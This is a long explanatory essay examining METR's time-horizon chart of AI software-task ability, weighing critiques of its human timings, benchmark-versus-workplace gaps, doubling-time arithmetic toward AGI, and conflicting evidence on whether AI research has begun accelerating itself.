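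Kwa also thinks people overrate the chart's precision. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. He writes that he has no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 hours or 6.5. The top of that interval is about eleven times the bottom, which is three and a half doublings, or two years of progress at the original rate. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than the individual figures, because a set of tasks that happens to be easy raises every model's horizon. But Kwa thinks it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the last one. Journalists who report a new record to the minute are reporting mostly noise.

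His third warning, that horizons differ enormously between kinds of work, matters most for AGI. When METR applied its method to other areas, it found similar horizons in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter ones in visual computer use, where a model must look at a screen and click on the right things. That difference would reduce a four-hour horizon to between about two and a half and six minutes. Kwa estimated that another Anthropic model had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

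*Where's my ten minute AGI?* (Ho, 2025) gives a historical example from the researcher Tamay Besiroglu. If someone had drawn the chart in the early 1990s using chess, computers would already have had time horizons of hours or days. The calculation relies on a speculative link between chess ratings and time, but the example still shows that a long horizon in one activity doesn't imply general ability. Some researchers saw chess as a step towards general intelligence, yet the chess machines of the time couldn't write even a short message. Software is a much broader activity than chess, so progress in it should be better evidence of general ability. METR has to test other kinds of work to find out how much better, and it has begun to do so. The first results showed exponential growth in those areas too, from very different starting points.

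The misreading of the trend line with the most practical consequences is about jobs. In the spring of 2025 the best models had horizons of about an hour, and Ho asked why people were still writing their own emails, most of which take far less time. He went through emails he had received and found that a model usually lacked something the writer knew, such as what two people had said in an earlier conversation or what sort of work the recipient wanted. METR's tasks don't test for this difficulty, because each one includes all the information needed to complete it.

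Kwa adds that some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, and that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work AI can take over. A model that fails half as often may fail in more complicated ways, so each failure may take a person longer to fix.

Most of these misreadings came from people who shared the chart. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, a critique of the chart, Marcus acknowledges that the paper never claimed its findings applied to tasks in general. Social media posts about it did, and he complains that none he saw considered that software might be a special case. Reporters can avoid the same mistake by specifying that the findings are about software tasks.

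### The quarrel over the human times

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin goes much further than Marcus and argues that the chart "cannot be saved". METR did not comment before the article appeared, though its staff have addressed most of the same points elsewhere.

Witkin's first complaint is that the tasks are unrealistic. Nobody else is working on the same problem, few tasks penalize a single mistake, and the environment changes only when the model changes it. METR acknowledges these limitations. It scored its longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", and no model it tested up to early 2025 succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half. Witkin thinks there is a strong case for making that the headline result.

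METR responds that models do worse on messy tasks but have been improving on them at a similar rate. That is a good answer to the question of how fast AI is progressing, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to replace a colleague with AI. METR also admits that even the messier half of its tasks is tidier than most people's jobs, where the trend could be slower.

Witkin also suspects that models had seen some of the answers. METR took 97 of its tasks from a collection called HCAST. They fall into 46 families, and he could identify 35 of them. Eleven of those have public solutions, and another ten have public tasks but no public solutions. He concludes that almost two thirds of the tasks carry some risk of having been seen. The families differ in size, so his count doesn't give the share of tasks, but a model that has memorised a solution gets credit for an ability it may not have. METR's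 one piece of evidence against his suspicion is a test on a small set of problems from its own unpublished code. Models did about as well as their horizons predicted, provided that METR measured the length of each problem by how long outside contractors took to solve it.

That proviso leads to Witkin's main objection, which is about the testers. METR recruited them mostly through its employees' professional networks. He calculates that a typical HCAST task had about three successful attempts. METR paid testers $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, so slow testers earned more. Only the fastest person on each task received a bonus for speed.

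It is hard to say how much the pay distorted the times. Suppose a tester on $75 an hour has a task that takes two hours on average. Dawdling for half an hour earns $37.50, while the bonus for being fastest is $150. Dawdling therefore earns more on average only if it lowers the chance of winning the bonus by less than 25 percentage points. With two or three rivals, some testers would gain by hurrying and others wouldn't. Ho thought the scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early and move on to something more profitable. METR also asked its testers to work as fast as they could.

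Witkin has better evidence that the times are too long. METR watched recordings of its testers and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, they spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. On problems from METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the engineers who maintained that code. A "five-hour" task that an AI model can do may therefore take an employee who already knows the code an hour or less.

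METR concedes this on its page for the chart, where it says the human times probably overestimate what an expert needs and recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer. So Witkin is right that "humans" is too broad a word for the people METR timed. A fair caption would be "software tasks, by how long a skilled person new to the project needs", but that is less catchy, and hardly anyone who shares the chart uses anything like it.

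### Does the slope survive?

Kwa considers the slope more important than any single model's horizon, and a wrong horizon doesn't necessarily mean a wrong slope. If METR's testers took k times as long as they should have on every task, each horizon would be k times too long, and

log2(h / k) = log2(h) − log2(k)

If the chart overstates every time horizon by the same factor, correcting it moves every point down by the same distance and leaves the slope unchanged. A tenfold error equals about 3.3 doublings. With a doubling time of seven months, AI would reach any given horizon only about two years later than the chart suggests.

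Witkin replies that the errors may not be equal. Anyone can pick out a shell script in three seconds, but on long tasks an expert may be much faster than someone unfamiliar with the work, so the times for long tasks would be the most inflated and the line would be too steep. He is right that this could happen. If METR had GPT-2's two seconds right but o3's 110 minutes should have been 11, there would be 8.4 doublings between the two models instead of 11.7. The doubling time would rise from a little over six months to about nine, which would still be remarkably fast growth. Kwa makes the same argument in general terms: the tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even a large error at one end changes the slope only a little.

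The argument fails over a short period, however. Between o3 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from 2025, the horizon rose from 110 minutes to 289, which is 1.4 doublings. If METR had overstated the length of the longest tasks by a factor of two, and Opus 4.5's horizon was therefore twice what it should be, only 0.4 doublings would remain. Kwa reports that his colleague Tom Cunningham raised this problem. Most of the longer tasks had no human completion times, so METR could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025. The long trend is therefore much better established than any recent change in it, but news stories are usually about the recent change.

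In November 2026 the blogger ErnestScribbler tested some of this in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculating the chart with the human times treated as uncertain, which METR hadn't done. Witkin had predicted that honest confidence intervals for the human times would be enormous. Allowing for uncertainty in those times widened the intervals for the models' horizons by 14%. If all testers shared an error as large as the usual difference between one tester and another, the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

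When ErnestScribbler also counted the failed human attempts that METR had left out, the horizons rose by 28 to 47%. If most people fail a task, the times of the few who succeed make it look easier than it is. Leaving out the failures therefore makes models look worse, so the errors in METR's human times don't all exaggerate AI's abilities. If METR gave the harder tasks to its better testers, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short and the true slope would be steeper than the published one. This possible bias remains untested because METR hasn't released the data.

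Nguyen and Fithian found a different flaw, in the scale itself. METR's original curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They instead estimated the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that the assumption is close to true except between about two and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on the chart.

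The time that testers spent reading instructions may be part of the reason. If a task takes five minutes to read and one minute to do, METR records six minutes, but for a model that reads instantly it is as easy as a one-minute task. GPT-4, from 2023, has a horizon of about four minutes, and o3, from two years later, has one of 110 minutes, so the leading models of that period all passed through the range where tasks were easier than their recorded times suggest. This may account for some of the apparent acceleration after 2023. Neither this nor the other statistical work gives a reason to doubt that models have improved very quickly at software tasks. Witkin goes too far in claiming that we can learn almost nothing from the chart. He has shown that we can learn little from it about how long a *particular* model's tasks would take an expert.

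### Running out of long tasks

By early 2026 METR had a more immediate problem: the models were getting too good for its tests. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. In January METR (2026) had enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 soon afterwards, and even the larger set could not measure it precisely. METR put its horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 hours to 66. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she didn't take the specific number literally. There were few very long tasks, and METR had guessed the human time for many of them.

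The interval is wide because METR needs tasks on both sides of the point at which a model succeeds half the time. When a model completes nearly everything, its score depends on a handful of the hardest tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, warned in April that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete. On 8 May METR added the last point on the old chart, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

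METR published the replacement on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models on abilities that matter for AI research, which they also describe in the title as "getting harder to measure". The new set includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and some that are more open-ended. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months.

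The pace of progress probably didn't double in 2026, although the new doubling time of 3.6 months is about half the seven months in the original paper. The seven months described the whole period since 2019, and the 2024 models in that paper, taken alone, gave a doubling time of 143 days, under five months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January update, had already put the rate at ten times a year, up from about three, which means doubling about every 3.6 months. So the line has been steeper since about 2024, and the new figure suggests it has stayed that way.

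The rate also depends on which tasks METR uses. When it repeated the exercise with SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems, the horizon doubled about every 70 days, roughly twice as fast as on METR's own tasks over the same period. METR suspects that the difference comes from the estimates of how long the problems take people. The SWE-bench Verified estimates assumed an engineer who already knew the code, which makes the easy problems look especially short. A twofold difference between two careful measurements of software ability is a good reason to distrust any forecast that needs the doubling time to be exactly right.

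### Work that a program can't mark

The November update also included tasks that call for judgment, on which the models did worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises MIT Technology Review's second article on the chart, which covered these results. In one test, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

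The likely explanation is how companies train their models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times and the training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best when a program can check the result immediately, as in mathematics and much of coding. It is harder to apply to choosing a new line of research, where nobody may know for a year whether the choice was good. Kwa had already noticed that any task a program can grade is also one a company can train on, so the original chart measured models on the sort of work that companies could most easily teach them.

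The judgment results are poor but improving. METR now rates Claude Opus 5.5 and other newer models "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. This seems to conflict with Faisal's summary, in which no model clears the bar on judgment-heavy work. It is easier to reconcile with METR's finding that none of the designs were useful, since a competent design may still not be worth using. Quoting only the improvement or only the lack of useful designs would leave out half of the result.

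Two ratings a year apart are too few to establish a trend. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish, because someone has to judge each answer, and judges are slow and disagree. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long criticised inflated claims about AI, welcomed the new tests, wasn't surprised by the results, and said that much more work was needed. For now, AI's progress is measured best where it is easiest to measure, and a reporter who shows only the exponential line gives readers no way of knowing that.

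### Figures from inside OpenAI and Google

Two days before METR's update, OpenAI reported that its models did worse on real tasks assigned by its employees than on the tasks in METR's original set. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used those figures and similar ones from Google to attack the way people use METR's chart. In his comparison, at a success rate of 80%, the horizon that benchmarks would predict was 33 times as long as the one OpenAI saw in its own work and 41 times as long as the one Google saw.

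Naam also made a comparison with the best model available anywhere on 1 September. Benchmarks implied an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. A chart reader might therefore expect AI to do three days' work reliably, but those ratios imply real horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

Naam writes that forecasters had to build models without real-world data, and that they should change their minds now that such data exist. He doesn't accuse METR of dishonesty. His article lists three objections from readers, each of which affects his numbers differently.

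One possibility is that Naam used the wrong measure. METR hadn't measured all of these models, so he estimated their horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single scale. Any error in the conversion carries over to his ratios. But even if the conversion made the benchmark horizons three times too long, gaps of 11 and 14 times would remain.

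Other readers suggested that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. That could help explain the ratios of 133 and 177, which compare those two companies with the best model from any developer. It can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, because for those Naam matched each company's data with its own models. He would like to include Anthropic, but it hasn't published comparable data, and it redacted most of the important evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Naam calls this secrecy irresponsible in a company that says AI will soon double its pace of progress.

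The most serious objection is that some real tasks are impossible. Employees ask for things that nobody could do, or describe them so badly that nobody could know what they want. If 15% of the tasks given to the invented model with a four-hour horizon are impossible, it must succeed at 94% of the possible ones to succeed at 80% overall. By the same formula as before, its 80% horizon falls from 48 minutes to about 10. If 19% are impossible, the horizon falls to a minute and a half, a 32-fold drop from 48 minutes that is very close to Naam's ratio for OpenAI. If 20% are impossible, the model has no 80% horizon.

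The 50% horizon falls much less. With 19% of the tasks impossible, it drops from four hours to about two hours 20 minutes. Repeating the comparison at 50% is therefore a simple test of this explanation. If the gap nearly closes, impossible requests or broken tasks account for most of it. If the gap stays near thirtyfold, the models really are much worse at everyday work than at benchmarks.

Impossible tasks do less to explain Naam's other finding, that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. A constant share of impossible tasks divides every model's horizon by the same number, so the doubling time stays the same. The share may have risen, since people tend to ask more of a better tool, and four months is a short time to measure growth. Still, this is the more damaging finding for anyone who uses METR's line to forecast, because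 people who defend the chart usually argue that its slope is right even if its levels are wrong.

Part of the gap in levels may come from the unit of measurement. METR counts the time a stranger to the project would need. If OpenAI and Google count the time their own employees would need, the same task is much shorter on their scale. METR found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained its code. Dividing Naam's 33 and 41 by those numbers leaves a gap of about two to eight times. That is about what one would expect from METR's finding that models do worse on messy work, and METR had always warned that horizons across the whole economy would range over several orders of magnitude.

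Naam's title is half right. METR's chart is a reasonable measurement of self-contained software work that a program can grade, but many of its most excited readers have wrongly read the vertical axis as hours of an employee's work. OpenAI and Google could narrow the remaining disagreement by publishing their success rates for tasks of every length and saying whose time they used to measure that length.

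## Whether a rising line can be extended to general intelligence

A trend line for software tasks could be perfectly accurate and still leave open whether AGI is near, because that conclusion needs three further assumptions: the trend continues, the measured skill stands for ability in general, and some reachable amount of it would be AGI. Someone who gave each assumption a 70% chance of being true, independently of the others, should give the conclusion only

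0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34

or about one chance in three. Most of the public argument has been about whether the trend will continue, which is probably the easiest assumption to defend over the next year or two.

### Straight lines on a graph

The best-known case for extending the trend is *Situational Awareness*, a long essay published in June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In its opening chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, he called it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 models would be able to do an AI researcher's job. Believing this, he wrote, "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph".

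Leopold Aschenbrenner's trend lines tracked what goes into AI models, measured in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The computing power behind the leading models had been growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold, and better algorithms had the same effect as another tripling. Together they increased what he calls effective compute tenfold a year. At that rate, it would grow nearly 100,000-fold from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the end of 2027, about as much as he estimated it had grown between GPT-2 and GPT-4. He thought GPT-2 had roughly the abilities of a preschooler and GPT-4 those of a smart high-school student, so another jump of that size might produce something like an expert colleague. He expected further gains from "unhobbling", which means giving a model tools or time to reason so that it can use abilities it already has.

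Arguments from inputs such as chips and money have one advantage over arguments from test scores, in that anyone can ask where next year's supply will come from. Their weakness is that they must convert computing power into ability. GPT-4 could pass exams that most adults would fail, but it could not find a pair of shoes and put them on, as a preschooler can. Aschenbrenner admitted that the comparison with schoolchildren was "highly imperfect". His forecast still depends on a comparison of this kind, because a 100,000-fold increase in computing power is not itself a measure of ability.

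Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, took up the argument in a September 2025 blog post, "Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again". Talk of an AI bubble reminded him of early 2020. He wrote that politicians and journalists had kept treating the pandemic as a remote possibility long after the trend made its timing and scale obvious, according to PPC Land's *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data*. His evidence was METR's chart and GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of realistic tasks from 44 occupations. He extended METR's line to eight-hour tasks by mid-2026, and METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February 2026.

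The comparison with the pandemic is a good one, but it supports both sides. Early in 2020 a forecaster knew that cases were doubling because each patient infected several other people. The forecaster also knew that the doubling would stop when too few people were left to infect, and that this was many doublings away. The journalists Schrittwieser criticises missed all this. But in every wave of the pandemic, growth slowed and cases then fell. Nobody knows what the equivalent of the uninfected population is for AI, or how much of it is left.

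The best evidence for extending METR's line comes from models released after METR drew it, since anyone can find a curve that fits old data. The models of late 2025 and 2026 beat the seven-month doubling time METR had published. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, puts the doubling time during 2025 at about 3.5 months. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to past results on four measures of ability, then scored each curve on how well it predicted results that had been held back. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four measures. Epoch attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

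### The trillion-pound baby

When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, alarmed posts filled social media. Marcus responded in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* with what he calls the "trillion pound baby fallacy". A baby that doubles its weight in four months won't keep doubling it until it leaves for college. If it did, a 7.5-pound newborn would reach a trillion pounds after 37 doublings, soon after its twelfth birthday. Marcus was referring to both the METR chart and a forecast that Anthropic's revenue would reach $2 trillion in 2030.

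He is right that no exponential lasts forever. But we know when babies stop growing because we have watched billions of them grow up, and we have no such record for AI industries. His objection applies equally to every exponential at every moment, so it can't be used to predict when this one will end. A critic could have raised it about the same trend in 2020, when the best model's time horizon was measured in seconds, and readers who took it as a forecast would have been wrong for the next six years.

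A more precise version of the objection concerns S-shaped curves. Many things grow exponentially at first and then level off at a ceiling. In the simplest such curve,

growth rate = r × (1 − x / K)

where r is the growth rate at the start, x is the current level and K is the ceiling. When x is a tenth of K, growth is only a tenth slower than it was at the start. METR's original doubling time of 207 days would have lengthened to 230, which is inside METR's own confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Yet only 3.3 doublings would remain below the ceiling. If the ceiling for software tasks were 50 hours, a model with a five-hour horizon would look like another point on a healthy exponential, and no later model would ever manage a month's work.

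A straight line that fits METR's chart can't rule out a nearby ceiling. The steepening since 2024 counts against one, because the growth rate of a single S-curve falls from the beginning. This evidence isn't conclusive, since a long exponential is often a series of S-curves in which a new method takes over as an old one flattens. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* attributes the recent pace to one such new method, reinforcement learning. Companies have been expanding it from a small base, so for a while it can grow much faster than their total computing budgets. The author expects a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of those budgets, but still gives a median estimate of three years until AGI.

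How far ahead is it reasonable to look, then? The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a crude rule for cases where nobody knows what will end a trend. If we are observing it at a random moment in its life, the chance that a trend n years old lasts at least another m years is

n / (n + m)

METR's trend line starts with GPT-2 in February 2019, so it is almost eight years old. Gott's rule gives it about an 84% chance of lasting another 18 months, 72% of lasting three years and 44% of lasting ten. Better information about chips or algorithms should override these numbers, but they show why one can believe the line for 2027 and distrust it for 2036.

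### Data, chips and money

Marcus lists energy and chips among the things that could stop AI's growth. Aschenbrenner himself raised the shortage of data. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion tokens, the short pieces into which models divide text. A cleaned copy of Common Crawl, a public archive of much of the web, held only about 30 trillion. Training on the same text repeatedly helps at first but adds almost nothing after about 16 passes. Aschenbrenner wrote that without something new, models would plateau despite the massive investment. He thought companies would find a way around the problem, partly because insiders told him so.

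*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compared how much better text and better model designs had contributed to past gains. Patel and Han took one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, then trained models on different combinations. Better text made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If those gains multiply, the total is 44-fold in six years, or about 0.27 orders of magnitude a year, which is roughly half the rate Aschenbrenner assumed. Their largest experiments used around a millionth of GPT-4's computing power, so they could have missed improvements that only help at larger scale. The result still weakens the idea that progress must stop when the raw text runs out, because most of the gain came from improving the text.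 It also suggests that further progress depends on people continuing to find or make better text.

The financial limit is easier to date. Aschenbrenner thought a computing cluster 1,000 times as powerful as GPT-4's would cost $100 billion or more and could plausibly be built by the end of 2027. For computing power to keep growing by half an order of magnitude a year after that, spending would have to grow by about 0.35 to 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, even if chips improved as fast as they did in the best years of Moore's law, by 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude a decade. At that rate, a single cluster would cost $10 trillion, almost a tenth of the world's yearly output, by 2032 or 2033.

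Nobody is likely to pay that much unless AI has already made the world much richer. A trend that depends on spending will therefore probably slow by the early 2030s, or sooner if investors lose patience, as Karpf expects them to. But this does little to refute Klein's callers, whose forecasts extend only to 2028.

### One kind of work and another

The second assumption, that software skill indicates general ability, has less evidence. Marcus points out that METR's chart doesn't show that a model with a 16-hour horizon can watch a two-hour film that nobody has seen before and discuss its plot sensibly. He suspects that much of the recent progress comes from connecting models to code interpreters and programs that check answers. It is fair to count such tools as part of a system's ability, but they help most in coding and mathematics, so their benefits may not extend far beyond those fields.

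Even within software, no single horizon describes what a model can do. Redwood Research reports that models can now often complete programming tasks that would take people months or even years, if the results are easy to check. One example is a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself. Naam, by contrast, found that horizons for reliable work inside OpenAI and Google were minutes long. The range from a few minutes to several months of human work spans more than ten doublings, and all of these tasks involve computers.

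GDPval was meant to give a wider view. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) praises the effort behind it, which took hundreds of experts and probably millions of dollars. But Epoch considers complex benchmarks a fundamentally flawed way to predict when AI can take over a job, and compares using them to searching under a streetlight. People build tests of what they can specify and mark. Much of a job involves things like noticing that the boss has asked for the wrong report, which is hard to test without giving the answer away.

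A defender can reply that an ability can be general without being equally strong everywhere. METR found exponential growth in several other kinds of work, including ones where models are far behind. If every line rises at a similar rate, which is a reasonable hypothesis, models will reach the same level in those areas after a delay that is easy to calculate.

### Counting the doublings

The number of doublings between two horizons is

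doublings = log2(target / start)

Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of about five hours. A working month is about 167 hours, so reaching a one-month horizon would take log2(167/5), or 5.1, doublings. The table gives the time this would take from November 2025 if horizons double every seven months, the long-run rate, or every 3.6 months, the recent rate. The second row uses METR's finding that horizons at 80% success are four to six times shorter. The third uses its finding that horizons in visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter.

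| Target, starting from a five-hour horizon | Doublings | Months at 7 months each | Months at 3.6 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A month of software work, 50% success | 5.1 | 35 | 18 |
| A month of software work, 80% success | 7.1 to 7.6 | 49 to 54 | 25 to 28 |
| A month of visual computer work, 50% success | 10.4 to 11.7 | 73 to 82 | 37 to 42 |
| A year of software work (2,000 hours), 50% success | 8.6 | 61 | 31 |
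| A 40-year career of software work, 50% success | 14.0 | 98 | 50 |

If the latest models can do a working week of software work, as The Information reported, three of the doublings in the first row have already happened. The other two would take seven to 14 months from November 2026, so models would be able to do a month of it between mid-2027 and early 2028.

The choice of doubling time makes a difference of 17 months in that row. Whether the skill carries over to other work matters more. If skill at other work lags by a factor of 40 to 100, that adds about three to four years at the slower pace and 19 to 24 months at the faster one. These figures assume that the lagging skill improves as quickly as programming does, which is far from certain because companies can train models on programming much more easily.

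The predicted date also depends on the target. A working month is a convenient choice, but none of the usual definitions of AGI includes a month. Moving the target from a month to a career adds about nine doublings, or two and a half to five years. Thomas Kwa of METR asks what a horizon of three years would mean. It might mean that a model could replace someone on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it could do the whole job without any. METR's tasks include no back-and-forth with people, so its data can't show which.

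### If each doubling is quicker than the last

All of these figures assume that every doubling takes equally long. Let T be the length of the first doubling, and suppose each later one takes d times as long as the one before. Then

time for n doublings = T × (1 + d + d² + … + d^(n−1))

With T at 3.6 months, a small change in d hardly matters at first and matters a great deal later.

| Each doubling takes... | 5 doublings | 14 doublings |
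|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last (d = 0.9) | 15 months | 28 months |
| the same time (d = 1) | 18 months | 50 months |
| 10% more time than the last (d = 1.1) | 22 months | 101 months |

In the first case, the doubling times never add up to more than 36 months, no matter how many doublings are included. The formula therefore gives an infinite horizon after three years. Forecasts of a sudden takeoff often contain a curve of this kind.

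There are respectable reasons to expect d to fall below 1. The usual one, which Todd gives in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that a model that has learned to plan and correct its errors over several weeks shouldn't need many new skills to keep going for several months. Kwa finds it plausible that AGI would have an infinite horizon, in which case the line must eventually curve upward. But he points out that most projects that take people months involve collaboration, which METR's self-contained tasks leave out, so longer tasks may still require new skills.

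Kwa's most telling example comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years. The group's model of AI progress has a parameter called the "Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor", which plays a similar role to d. According to Kwa, changing that parameter alone can move the predicted arrival of the first automated coder, an AI that could take over a company's programming, from 2028 to 2050.

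That is a range of 22 years, and no other assumption considered here moves the date by much more than five years. The data can't narrow the range much, because over five doublings, changing d from 0.9 to 1.1 makes a difference of only seven months, which the uncertainty in METR's most recent points could easily hide. Anyone who uses a trend line to predict a single year for AGI has chosen a value of d, usually without mentioning it, and a reporter who interviews them should ask what it was.

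### Whether progress has already sped up

The most likely cause of a low d is recursive self-improvement. If AI is already speeding up its own development, the effect should be visible in measures of progress. Several organisations published such measures in the autumn of 2026, but their results conflict.

Epoch's index, the ECI, covers the widest range of abilities. Epoch assumes that each model has a single level of ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and chooses these numbers to fit as many results as possible with the curve

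expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. When the best models reach full marks on one benchmark, harder ones still separate them, so the index never runs into a ceiling of 100. In September 2026 Epoch reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year for two years. In November its newsletter, The Epoch Brief, gave Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model, a record 174, which was above that trend.

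The points on this scale have no natural size. The forum post *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares them to IQ points, where the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 115 to 130 only because of how psychologists built the scale. The post adds that the ECI and METR's horizon may share a distortion. If so, the acceleration both showed in 2024 is weaker evidence than it would be if the two measures were independent.

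METR also studied progress inside Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that the company's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the speedup. Mowshowitz concludes that full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away.

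The recent speed-up may have a more ordinary explanation than AI agents. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist looked at each company's models separately. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. AI agents were too weak in 2024 to have plausibly caused OpenAI's speed-up, and Anthropic's may have come later simply because it began large-scale reinforcement learning later. Each company sped up once. If the two changes had been separate boosts to the whole field, the leading models would now be improving at four times the old rate, but they aren't.

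dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's models with several other trend lines. The points also fit a one-time jump, when the company introduced its Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. That would still be a speed-up, but a smaller one. For a forecast the difference is large, because a one-time jump moves the line up and leaves the later doublings as long as they were.

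The most dramatic curve came from OpenAI on 22 November. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the company's pretraining losses and argued that they are the key to understanding progress. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning:

loss = average of −ln(p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. OpenAI measured it on its own computer code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Turned back into typical probabilities, those are 37%, 40% and 47%. Nobody could have guessed from the last step, from 40% to 47%, that famous theorems would follow.

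In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the loss had fallen by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70. Reaching that range from 0.76 would take five or six months at the new rate and about three years at the old one.

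Extending a line that has existed for only nine months is risky. The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, gives an ordinary explanation for the bend. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, so when it solved the problem, two years of human research and a stock of unused computing power took effect together. A company can catch up like that only once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, relays another concern, that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. He also reports, but doubts, the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artifact of measurement.

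The flat part of OpenAI's curve is as informative as the steep part. By Mowshowitz's reading, pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. One S-curve flattened and another took over, as people who believe in long exponentials would expect. This also means that loss misses much of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, makes the same point on the company's behalf in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, while publishing its own falling curve.

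Loss and capability diverged again in 2026, this time in the other direction. OpenAI's loss broke from its trend, but the ECI and METR's own capability index did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that on 5 December METR researchers suggested an explanation, that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning. METR presents this as a hypothesis that has had less review than its usual reports. Until someone settles the question, the sevenfold figure is good evidence about how OpenAI's models predict code, but poor evidence that AI in general is improving seven times as fast.

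Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up. According to Decrypt's October 2026 article "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet", the lab's internal index of capability rose at a steady rate. AI was writing most of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The next month Koray Kavukcuoglu, whom The News International calls the lab's chief, named recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

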